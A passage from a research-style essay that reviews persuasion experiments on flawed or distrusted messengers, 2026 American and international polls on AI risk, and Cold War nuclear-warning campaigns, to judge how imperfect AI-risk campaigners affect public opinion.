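### One warning from six sources

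An experiment in China in April 2026 came closer to testing the messenger alone. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes how 635 adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post on Weibo, a Chinese social network, about a risk from AI. The risk was either "visible" or "invisible", and the post came from one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular science commentator. Participants rated the credibility of the information and their fear of AI. They rated their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing the post.

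This design could show whether a warning from an AI company frightens people less than the same warning from scientists. The ratings of trust in science could also show a credibility spillover, in which a company's warning changes how much people trust scientists. Zhang's description of the data gives no results. About 106 people saw each source, which is enough to detect a gap of roughly 0.4 standard deviations between two sources but too few to rule out a smaller one. Chinese and American audiences may also differ considerably in how they view governments and companies.

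### Scientists who take sides

Many researchers stay out of politics because they think they would lose the public's trust by advocating. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this in the summer of 2014. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, by one of Kotcher's colleagues, reports that more than 1,200 American adults read the biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him, which varied from person to person.

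According to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, five of the six posts did not harm the credibility of Wilson or his colleagues. The exception called for building more nuclear power stations. This is one of the few experiments to measure the credibility of a speaker's colleagues.

The study detected no harm, but with about 200 people reading each post, it had only about an even chance of detecting a fall of a fifth of a standard deviation. A scientist politely stating an opinion is also a very mild case of a flawed messenger. A scandal, such as the 2009 leak of climate scientists' emails, might affect colleagues quite differently. Simon Donner of the University of British Columbia welcomed the study, but *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) quotes his warning that scientists should not take it as a "green light"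 to say anything they like.

Some of the same researchers then asked whether a controversial demand reduces trust more than a mild one. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, showed 2,453 Americans a newspaper article by the same Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some people read only about the danger, while others also read a proposal for a mild or controversial law. For flu, the mild law would put up signs about hand-washing, and the controversial law would require everyone to have a yearly flu jab.

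Participants rated Wilson's credibility from 1 to 8. His rating was 0.38 points lower when he called for compulsory flu jabs than when he only described the danger. On severe weather, the controversial proposal raised his rating by 0.26 points. The controversial proposals on marijuana and climate change made no significant difference; Beall and colleagues' *Correction* (2019) gives the changes as −0.17 and −0.01. The mild proposals raised his credibility on severe weather and climate change and did not significantly lower it on any topic.

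Beall's experiment gives some support to Soares's advice to ask for strong rules, since a strong demand lowered trust on only one subject out of four. But mild demands never lowered trust, which counts against Soares's further claim that they do harm. None of the proposals came near a worldwide halt to AI development. Part of the effect also depended on Wilson's apparent motives, especially whether readers thought he wanted to serve the public or to persuade it, and an invented scientist with no company and no book to sell has an advantage there.

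### Warning about what one is building

OpenAI and Anthropic warn about powerful AI while building it. The nearest well-studied equivalent is a climate scientist who wastes energy. In a study described in Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber gave about 3,000 Americans short stories about a fictional climate researcher who advised people to use less energy. They found he was much less credible if he used a lot of energy himself.

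In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), Attari, Krantz and Weber also tested whether a messenger's energy use affects support for the policy he recommends. In May 2017, 3,646 Americans read about a distinguished researcher who gave a talk on climate change and recommended one public policy, such as a carbon tax. An audience member then asked him how much energy he used at home. In one version, he had a modest house and efficient appliances. In the other, he had a large house and a high energy bill, with no mention of plans to improve either.

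On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the thrifty researcher scored 0.51 and the wasteful one 0.07. Support for the policy he recommended differed much less. It was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when he was wasteful, as if one person in five had moved down one step. For renewable energy, the most popular of the six policies, the gap was 0.07 and could have been due to chance.

The study probably overstates the fall in credibility. Two of the six statements on the scale were about the researcher's conduct, including whether his behaviour was consistent with his advice. Anyone who understood the story would rate him lower on that one, whatever they thought of his science. The study also had no group that heard nothing about his house, so part of the gap may come from the thrifty version raising his credibility.

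Attari and her co-authors give credibility more weight than the 0.2 would suggest. Among the people who read about a carbon tax, 69 of the 81 who found the researcher most credible supported it, compared with 4 of the 34 who found him least credible. But people who already oppose carbon taxes may find a researcher less credible because he proposes one. The random comparison, which avoids this problem, showed a small effect.

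If the same holds for AI, a critic who calls Amodei or Altman a hypocrite can badly damage his reputation but weaken the demand for regulation much less. That would make sense, because people can judge a law on its merits without admiring whoever proposed it. The adviser's own behavior may matter more when the advice is about personal choices. Attari and her co-authors cite a study in which advocates of solar panels were far better at persuading others to install them if they had installed their own.

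They also found that hypocrites can regain credibility by changing their behavior. In another experiment, with 1,772 people, some participants learned that the researcher used to waste energy but had since partly or completely reformed. Either change restored his credibility to about that of a researcher who had always been careful.

An AI company can't reform so easily without closing, but it can make sacrifices for its principles. The Department of War blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In Slingshot Strategies' poll, respondents from both parties praised Anthropic for refusing, but the question described the refusal in flattering terms, so the praise is weak evidence. An employee who resigns over the danger, as Jacob Coxon did, is more like the reformed researcher.

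Attari's climate experiments tested the effect of a messenger's inconsistency but not of self-interest, which limits how well they apply to AI. A scientist with a large house gains nothing by exaggerating global warming, whereas Serazio suspects that AI companies profit from the fear of their products.

### When the audience forgets who said it

During the Second World War, psychologists studying an American army propaganda film found that it seemed to become more persuasive with time. The gap in opinion between soldiers who had seen it and soldiers who hadn't was wider after nine weeks than after five days. They called this a sleeper effect. They eventually proposed that people resist an argument from a source they distrust, but after a while remember the argument without thinking of its source.

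If this happened reliably, a discredited campaigner would only have to wait for the message to persuade people. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 sets of results to test whether it does. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much people's agreement with a message changed between the first test and a later one. The later test came an average of 18 days after people heard the message.

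| What people received | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| A message from a credible source | −0.21 |
| A message with a reason to distrust it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

People who had a reason to distrust the message became slightly more persuaded over time, but the views of people who had received no message shifted by the same amount. On average, then, the discredited speaker did not become more persuasive with time. The gap between him and the credible speaker narrowed a little because the credible speaker's influence faded.

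The comparison with silence matters more for deciding whether a flawed messenger should speak. Immediately afterwards, people who had heard a discredited message agreed with it 0.19 standard deviations more than people who had heard nothing. This means the average person who heard the message agreed with it more than about 58% of those who hadn't. Only one of the 26 immediate comparisons went the other way, by 0.02. At the later test, the difference was 0.30.

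So distrust usually weakened a message without turning people against it. The rational listener described earlier behaves similarly, since a messenger who gives her no information can't make her less worried. This is evidence against the view that a disreputable campaigner is automatically worse than none. But a group's average can rise while some of its members move away from the message's position, and the break-even calculation depends on those people. Kumkale and Albarracín studied what people thought of the argument, and did not look at whether the speaker had hurt anyone else's reputation.

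A real sleeper effect, an increase of about 0.25, appeared only when people learned of the fault after taking in the argument and were willing and able to think about the subject. It might occur when a reader finishes an article about AI and only then learns that its author is notorious. It would almost never occur with Musk or Altman, because most people already have an opinion of them.

Reminders of the source, which political opponents can repeat every week, may also undo the effect. In one early experiment, agreement fell by 0.21 when the researchers reminded people of the source just before the later test, and rose by 0.11 when they didn't. Both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no change.

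These studies are only indirect evidence about warnings on AI. School and university students made up 95% of the samples, and the typical group hearing a discredited message had 27 people. The messages were about topics like a four-day working week rather than the possibility that everyone might die.

### Weak arguments and false alarms

Campaigners with one good argument often add several poor ones to win over a few more people. Whether this works seems to depend on the audience. In a 1984 experiment by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, students read either three or nine arguments for a new university exam. Students who would never have to sit the exam found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were bad. Students who would have to sit it found nine arguments more persuasive than three when the arguments were good, but less persuasive when they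 were bad.

A long list of poor arguments might therefore help with people who are half listening and do harm with people paying attention, such as legislators' staff. The students read arguments that were all good or all bad, so the comparison doesn't show how much one bad argument would weaken a good one. Some psychologists think people may reject a trusted expert's poor argument at first and later be swayed by it, because they remember the expert and forget how poor the argument was.

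Engagious also tested a script by imaginary AI optimists, and participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. In July, participants rejected the campaigners' claim that AI makes people dumber, because they used AI and didn't feel any dumber. Engagious doesn't report whether the weak arguments in either script made people doubt the better ones alongside them.

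A prediction that fails in public is a more serious fault. A rational listener should trust a source less after a false alarm, and weather forecasters have issued enough of them to show how people respond. In a 2009 study, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different shares of false warnings. They estimated that a tornado would kill between 12% and 29% more people where that share was one standard deviation higher. The likely reason is that residents had stopped taking shelter, although Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and didn't observe whether residents took shelter.

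Other evidence is less worrying. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found little sign that an unnecessary evacuation order made people ignore the next one. In an experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people use a computer's advice to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Slightly reducing the computer's false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed its advice, but telling them the probability of frost made them follow it more often and make better decisions.

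That last result supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's plea for campaigners to admit uncertainty, and it suggests that people can use a number when given one. But someone in Oklahoma may hear many tornado warnings in a lifetime and usually knows within the hour whether each was right. Warnings about AI often have no date, or a date several years off, so both sides can keep arguing about whether they failed. Also, few people suspect the weather service of issuing tornado warnings to raise money. The tornado findings therefore can't show how large the effect would be for AI, but failed AI warnings probably also risk leading people to ignore later ones.

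### Extreme groups and moderate ones

Leicht and MacAskill both fear that radicals damage moderates who share their cause. Experiments on protest movements have tested this more directly than any of the research on speakers, and they often find that radicals help moderates.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran online experiments on animal rights and climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a more extreme group in the same movement. Reading about the extreme group increased support for the moderate one. Next to people who destroyed property, the moderates seemed less radical, and participants identified with them more.

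Extreme tactics, such as violence and damage to property, produced the effect, but extreme aims did not. This matters for AI because the best-known radicals have extreme aims and ordinary tactics. Yudkowsky and Soares pursue a worldwide halt by writing books, giving talks and meeting politicians, so these results give no reason to expect their demand alone to make moderates look more attractive. The results also don't justify violence such as the petrol bomb at Altman's home, because a survey answer in favour of a moderate group does not make up for an attack on somebody's family.

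Two of the same researchers, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, had earlier found that extreme protest backfires. In six experiments they ran with Chloe Kovacheff, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, people identified less with a movement after reading about protests that were highly disruptive or harmed others. The movements included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. The two sets of results are compatible if extreme protest mainly damages whoever the public thinks is responsible. People who see a single movement will blame that movement, while people who see two groups may prefer the calmer one.

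In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found a similar split. They gave participants invented newspaper articles about a British campaign over sustainable food at a university (485 people) and an American campaign against fracking (455 people). In the British experiment, the presence of radicals raised support for the moderates. In the American one, it lowered support for the radicals instead, and people who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics.

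Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory in a 2024 study. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British protest group, spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Within about two weeks, people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and supported it more. Because the protest and the moderate group were real, this evidence is more persuasive than a study using an invented article. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to hear about the protest, so someone who had become more interested in the climate that fortnight might have noticed Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth for that reason.

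Friends of the Earth had been a familiar name in Britain for decades, so people could easily tell it apart from the protesters on the motorway. Leicht doubts that the public could do the same with AI groups that share donors, staff and vocabulary. For example, the rich donor whom MacAskill failed to interest saw no moderate group to prefer. An AI organisation that wants to benefit from its movement's radicals, or just to survive them, has good reason to make its name and demands well known before they do something outrageous.

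### Which faults do most damage

None of these experiments tested one fault of AI campaigners, their narrow social base. Surveys have found that American women worry more about AI than men do and favour pausing it more, although most of the prominent messengers are men. That is slight evidence against the idea that people listen only to speakers like themselves, though women might have been even more worried if other women had warned them.

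The table sets out the evidence for each fault. A dash means that none of the studies described here measured the effect.

| Fault | Effect on the messenger | Effect on the message | Effect on others | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a political position | Usually none found; depends on the proposal | — | None found among a scientist's colleagues | — |
| Acting against one's own warning | Large loss of credibility; changed behaviour restores it | Small fall in support for the policy | — | Weak: some people object to Musk's warnings on this ground |
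| Low credibility | Distrust is the starting point | Weaker at first, but still more persuasive than silence | — | Weak: conservatives doubted the company heads |
| Weak arguments | — | Harmful with attentive listeners, sometimes helpful with others | — | Weak: people rejected some poor arguments |
| False alarms | — | Mixed: people may respond less to later warnings | — | — |
| Extreme tactics | Support falls in some experiments | People identify less with the movement | Moderates often gain if people can tell them apart | — |
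| Narrow social base | — | — | — | Very weak: women worry more, though most messengers are men |

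## What opinion surveys show about concern and trust

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI worried them and was moving too fast, so a campaigner who says only that AI is dangerous has fewer people left to persuade.

### What Americans said in September 2026

Public First, a British research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 63% of them saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, made up of 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

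"Moderate risk" has no number attached, and people can be somewhat concerned about a danger they consider remote, so we can't conclude that two-thirds of Americans expect AI to kill them. The 17% are harder to discount because "almost certainly" is close to Yudkowsky's view, but some of them may have picked the gloomiest answer to show how much they dislike AI.

Many people also worry about a different danger from the one campaigners stress. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans did worry about models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

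Other pollsters asked that month about the pace of AI development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a poll by Ipsos for Reuters. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports one by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette.

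| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Pausing AI development to reduce the risks | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Ipsos for Reuters | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Whether a slowdown would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
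| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | What AI companies should do, from four options | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| Bryson Gillette | Late September | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% oppose |

In every poll that offered the choice, more people favoured a slower pace than opposed one. NORC recruits its panel by random selection, so its figure shouldn't depend much on who volunteers for surveys.

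Opinions were less settled than the headlines implied, though. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one. The other half were unsure or didn't answer. Nearly a third also had no view on whether a slowdown would be good. Those people may be the main audience for a campaign, and nobody knows how they would react to an abrasive one.

### How wording and sponsors affect the answers

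In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate safety. Support was much higher in an earlier survey for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tight limits on AI, where just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. Bryson Gillette carried out that survey too, questioning 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and published the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

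Support for a pause is unlikely to have halved in a year that included the Hugging Face attack. The difference probably comes from the answer choices. Quinnipiac made people pick one of four options, so anyone who liked the idea of stopping but preferred a slowdown chose the slowdown. Bryson Gillette's participants judged each approach separately and could support as many as they liked.

At least a few of the participants who worked in AI must have supported contradictory approaches, because 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation. Participants also accepted arguments for and against building superhuman AI, with 67% calling solving major scientific problems a good reason to build it and 66% calling possible human extinction a good reason not to. Those two answers are consistent, but a sponsor could quote only the one it prefers.

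Before answering, respondents also read that several companies were trying to build such systems, and that many AI researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or even weeks. The text mentioned benefits as well as risks, but the answers still show what people think after a short briefing. That is useful for planning a campaign, but it doesn't show what the public thinks without one.

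Wording also changes how much people seem to care about winning the race. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 73% chose safety while 23% chose staying ahead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half of people in the AP-NORC poll thought competing with China should be a high priority. But 59% of participants in the Future of Life Institute's survey called competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Americans who must choose seem to put safety first, but many of them also want to win. So Karnofsky's fear that a warning will make listeners want their own side to build AI first is still reasonable.

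A sponsor's interests usually affect a poll's questions and headlines more than its arithmetic. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reported that three-quarters of adults wanted strong regulation. Quinnipiac, a pollster with no campaign to run, found that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, so the institute doesn't appear to have inflated support for regulation. Other polls provide much weaker backing for the institute's figure on a pause.

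### Whether people have become more worried

Pollsters rarely repeat a question about AI word for word, which is the only reliable way to measure a change in opinion. Quinnipiac did so in March and September 2026. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The pollsters called this little changed from March, although the Hugging Face attack and several resignations happened in between. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who saw AI's effect on society as negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the three-point rise could be chance.

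Comparisons over longer periods are rougher. Trippenbach and colleagues, writing in late 2025, noted that around 60% of people in surveys from both 2023 and 2025 said they were concerned about losing control of AI. They found no strong evidence that fear of existential risk was growing. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes an earlier YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, in which 63% of 1,118 voters favoured regulation to prevent superintelligence altogether. Bryson Gillette's 58% in 2026 is no higher, though the questions differ.

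Concern was lower before ChatGPT. AI Impacts, a research group that keeps a list of such surveys, cites one from 2018 in which 41% of Americans supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. People did not then see critical AI failures as a priority. In early 2026, 42% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% expected a positive one, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

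The Existential Risk Observatory did find a steep rise in the number of Americans who name AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of human extinction. This fits with the flat results above if most people were already willing to call AI worrying when asked, but only later began to think of it themselves. If so, publicity and events have mostly made an existing worry easier to recall, and have persuaded fewer people than the Observatory's figures first suggest.

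### Why polls can't say who changed people's minds

The September polls came when much else was happening, soon after the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation. Evan Hubinger, Coxon's former colleague at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown just before Public First began its interviews. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and the president rejected a slowdown, while campaigners were active throughout.

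Insiders' warnings may have reached more people than the Hugging Face attack did. Most people in Engagious' small focus groups in mid-August had never heard of the attack. About five weeks later, 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos sample said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, The Straits Times reported. But people tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news.

A pollster could learn more about what changes opinion by asking the same question every week and looking for a jump after each event, but the causes would still be hard to separate. An employee may resign partly because of an incident, a campaigner may quote the resignation letter, and a newspaper may print it because campaigners have made the subject familiar. Anger over data centres, fear for jobs and general dislike of technology companies also push opinion in the same direction.

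A Russian survey offers a crude comparison. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*, a newspaper report, describes an online survey of 1,800 Russian adults from 3 to 6 November 2026. It says more than 60% thought fears of AI escaping human control were justified, but its figures, 18% "definitely" and 41% "rather", add up to 59%. Another 31% thought the fears were exaggerated. The best-known campaigners speak mainly to American and British audiences, so the result suggests that widespread concern doesn't depend entirely on them, although their warnings also spread through the news.

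Who worries, and about what, also varies by country. In Russia, 68% of people over 60 thought the fears justified, compared with 49% of those aged 18 to 29, whereas in the United States the young worry more. In Bulgaria, Fakti.bg's *76% of Bulgarians expect artificial intelligence to change their lives* reports that 44% of 1,002 people interviewed in October named job losses among their biggest concerns about AI, while only 15% named the loss of human control over important decisions. An AI trade fair commissioned that survey, so campaigners aren't the only sponsors with an interest.

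### Concern and priority

People who think AI is very dangerous may still vote on other issues, such as food prices. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which employs two co-authors of the 18-message test, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, Trippenbach and colleagues report.

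Online searches followed the same pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and the international summit of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to AI. Reports of a few deaths that any parent could imagine seem to have raised public curiosity more than years of warnings from eminent scientists. Trippenbach and his co-authors want campaigners to use such stories, so they had a reason to notice this contrast, but it is large.

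By 2026 AI probably ranked higher among people's concerns. In a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, reported by GZERO Media (2026) in June, just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. Fewer chose immigration, energy security or rivalry between great powers. However, asking about the next five years favours a technology that people expect to grow. The same people might have ranked AI lower if the question had been about today's problems, as Seismic's was.

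In April 2026, Chapman University surveyed 1,221 adults about their fears and, for the first time, included questions about AI's harm to politics and to the economy. Harm to politics ranked third (51.9% were afraid or very afraid) and harm to the economy ranked seventh (49.7%). *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, an article on the Greek news site Gazzetta, reported that AI had entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time. This isn't evidence of a trend, because AI could not have made the list before those questions were included.

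November's exit poll is stronger evidence of how much the issue matters to voters because the people who answered it had just voted, but it grouped AI with data centres. Voters angry about a noisy data centre nearby would therefore give the same answer as voters afraid of extinction.

Campaigners therefore have more to gain from raising the issue's priority than from making people worry. A shocking messenger might be good at that, since shocking people attract attention. None of these surveys shows whether that attention lasts until an election.

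### Republicans and Democrats

Democrats and Republicans are about equally likely to see AI as a serious risk, but they differ more about slowing it down. In October 2025, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose one of the two highest of five risk levels. The difference by age was larger, as 57% of people aged 18 to 25 chose those levels, compared with 44% of people over 64.

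In the Politico poll a year later, about 72% of voters on the left and 61% of those on the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze grouped voters as left or right by how they had voted in 2024. The gap was slightly wider on a pause, which 58% of the left and 44% of the right favoured, although more people on the right favoured a pause than opposed one. The gap was widest in the AP-NORC poll, where 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly.

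These polls can't show whether a party divide opened up as the president argued against a slowdown, because each used a different question. The Wisconsin question was about risk in general, and people who agree about a risk can disagree about whether government should act on it. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties still wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. Republicans were keener than Democrats on competing with other countries, and Democrats were keener on protecting the environment, so a message that emphasizes either may divide the parties.

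Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. The AP-NORC poll found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Steve Bannon, a close ally of the president, and Sanders have both called for federal action. Opinion on climate change has been far more partisan, and a prominent campaigner who tied the warning about AI to one party could make opinion on AI more partisan too. Others would find that damage hard to repair, while the campaigner would lose little popularity among supporters.

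### Whom people trust

Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust at all in them, 29% did not have much, and only 3% had a lot. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the companies.

The share of Americans who told Gallup they had little or no confidence in large technology companies rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2025 and 41% in 2026, according to *Người Mỹ lo ngại về những tác động của Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Văn Hóa. The nine-point rise in the last year is too large to be chance, though the question covers far more than AI.

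A hypocritical or self-interested warning from a company head therefore can't reduce trust in company heads by much. It matters more whether the warning also reduces trust in university researchers and independent campaigners, whom people trust more to begin with. When the Future of Life Institute's survey asked people whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety, university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists ranked highest, according to Bryson Gillette.

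But one person in five trusted nobody, and that answer was more common among some of the groups campaigners most want to reach. It was given by 30% of people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, 29% of conservatives and 31% of Republican women. The figure was also above average, at 26%, among people who knew a good deal about what AI can already do. Evidently, worrying about AI doesn't make people trust the experts who share their worry. Either distrust makes people worry, because they think nobody competent is in charge, or the same temperament produces both, and a single survey can't show which.

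In a national panel from 2023 to 2025, Americans rated AI scientists worse overall than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared perceptions of the three groups' credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. Political ideology and choice of media predicted opinions of AI scientists much less well than opinions of climate scientists.

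A poor rating for prudence is ambiguous evidence about the effect of warnings. Yudkowsky argues that AI scientists are causing unintended consequences, so people he persuades should rate them as less prudent. A successful campaign could therefore lower the score of "AI scientists", a category that would include both the researchers who issue the warnings and the engineers they are warning about.

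### Whether trust in researchers has fallen

If flawed messengers damage the credibility of everyone who gives a similar warning, trust in independent AI researchers should have fallen as warnings multiplied. None of the published survey series described here can test this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel comes closest. *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that opinions of AI scientists did not significantly improve from 2024 to 2025. But the panel ended before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out and long before the warnings of September 2026, and it did not separate independent researchers from those at companies.

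The other surveys have different gaps. Gallup's series covers enough years but is about companies, while Bryson Gillette asked about university and non-profit researchers only in 2025. In the 2018 survey that AI Impacts lists, people trusted university researchers more than technology companies to develop AI, and in 2025 university researchers also ranked above company staff for trust in their safety advice. That is mildly reassuring, but the two questions were different, and the level of trust could have fallen a long way without changing the order.

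A useful survey series would measure trust in university researchers, company employees and campaign groups separately, using the same wording every few months. It would also need to cover scientists in other fields, because confidence in scientists in general fell among Republicans after the Covid-19 pandemic for reasons unrelated to AI. If trust in AI researchers fell only as fast as trust in other scientists, Yudkowsky and Altman would probably not be to blame.

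## Earlier public warnings and what followed

Nobody knows yet what the worry that pollsters recorded in 2026 will lead to. Warnings about nuclear war and climate change are old enough that people have seen what followed, but it is hard to tell which parts the warnings caused.

### The nuclear freeze campaign

In 1979, American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons. That December Randall Forsberg, a young American disarmament researcher, told a meeting of these groups to demand that the Soviet Union stop as well, because she thought most Americans would then agree. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that the new demand won in nine of the ten states that voted on it in 1982, and that five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%. Forsberg's change also makes sense in the race model described earlier, where a leader who takes more care alone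 loses.

The campaign's leaders worried about looking like imperfect messengers. Many were pacifists, and their first coordinator, Randy Kehler, had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War. They put the headquarters in St Louis, far from the peace groups of the East Coast, to seem more mainstream. President Ronald Reagan still said in November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign, though the FBI had no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. Average support in the 1983 polls was almost the same as in 1982, so the accusation doesn't seem to have reduced public support much.

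Popular support did not produce a nuclear freeze. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, the Senate defeated a similar one, and Reagan won re-election in 1984 without negotiating a freeze. The press lost interest after 1983 and the movement shrank. Yet by the early 1990s the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing and deploying new nuclear weapons and had cut their arsenals, and Wittner gives the campaign much of the credit.

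His best evidence comes from the campaign's opponents. David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, recalled that many in the administration saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of its defence programme. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, ran a group from several departments to argue against the freeze around the country. In April 1982, weeks after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The campaign evidently affected what the president said and how his officials spent their time.

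The treaties are harder to credit to the movement, because they came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, when it was already in decline. Gorbachev said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups, but he was talking to an American newspaper, and a weak economy and an expensive army gave him other reasons to want treaties. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* reports that Reagan was under pressure from allies too, with West European leaders already pressing him in early 1981 to resume talks about missiles in Europe.

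Most likely, the campaign made arms control more attractive to an American president, but he could do little about it until he had a willing partner. If so, public concern, or at least some of its effect on politicians, has to last until there is an opportunity to act.

The freeze campaign also complicates Leicht's objection that mass movements cling to simple demands while useful policies change. The campaigners did keep to their original demand, but the two governments eventually agreed to a different policy, which included deep cuts. A crude slogan can still create pressure for a better policy if officials have one ready.

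### What *The Day After* changed

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it (Overpeck, 2012, *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*). Trippenbach and colleagues cited it as a warning that changed opinions about nuclear war, but research from the time only partly supports this claim.

*The Day After*'s makers had promised a film without politics, but Overpeck shows that the screenwriter's listed sources all favoured disarmament or stressed how terrible a nuclear war would be. The director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions to "call Ronald Reagan a liar". Freeze groups obtained advance copies and planned viewing parties, while conservatives complained that they had not been sent any.

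Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone before and after the film on the night it was broadcast. Opinions on weapons and nuclear war hardly changed. There was also no sign of a new movement in calls and letters to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups. The one surprise was that support for Reagan rose, as it often does for a president in a crisis.

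Reagan's officials may have contributed to that. Right after the film, Secretary of State George Shultz agreed on ABC that nuclear war was unacceptable and said this was why America needed its weapons. The presenter, Ted Koppel, asked him twice what ordinary citizens could do, and Shultz suggested only that they support the president's policies.

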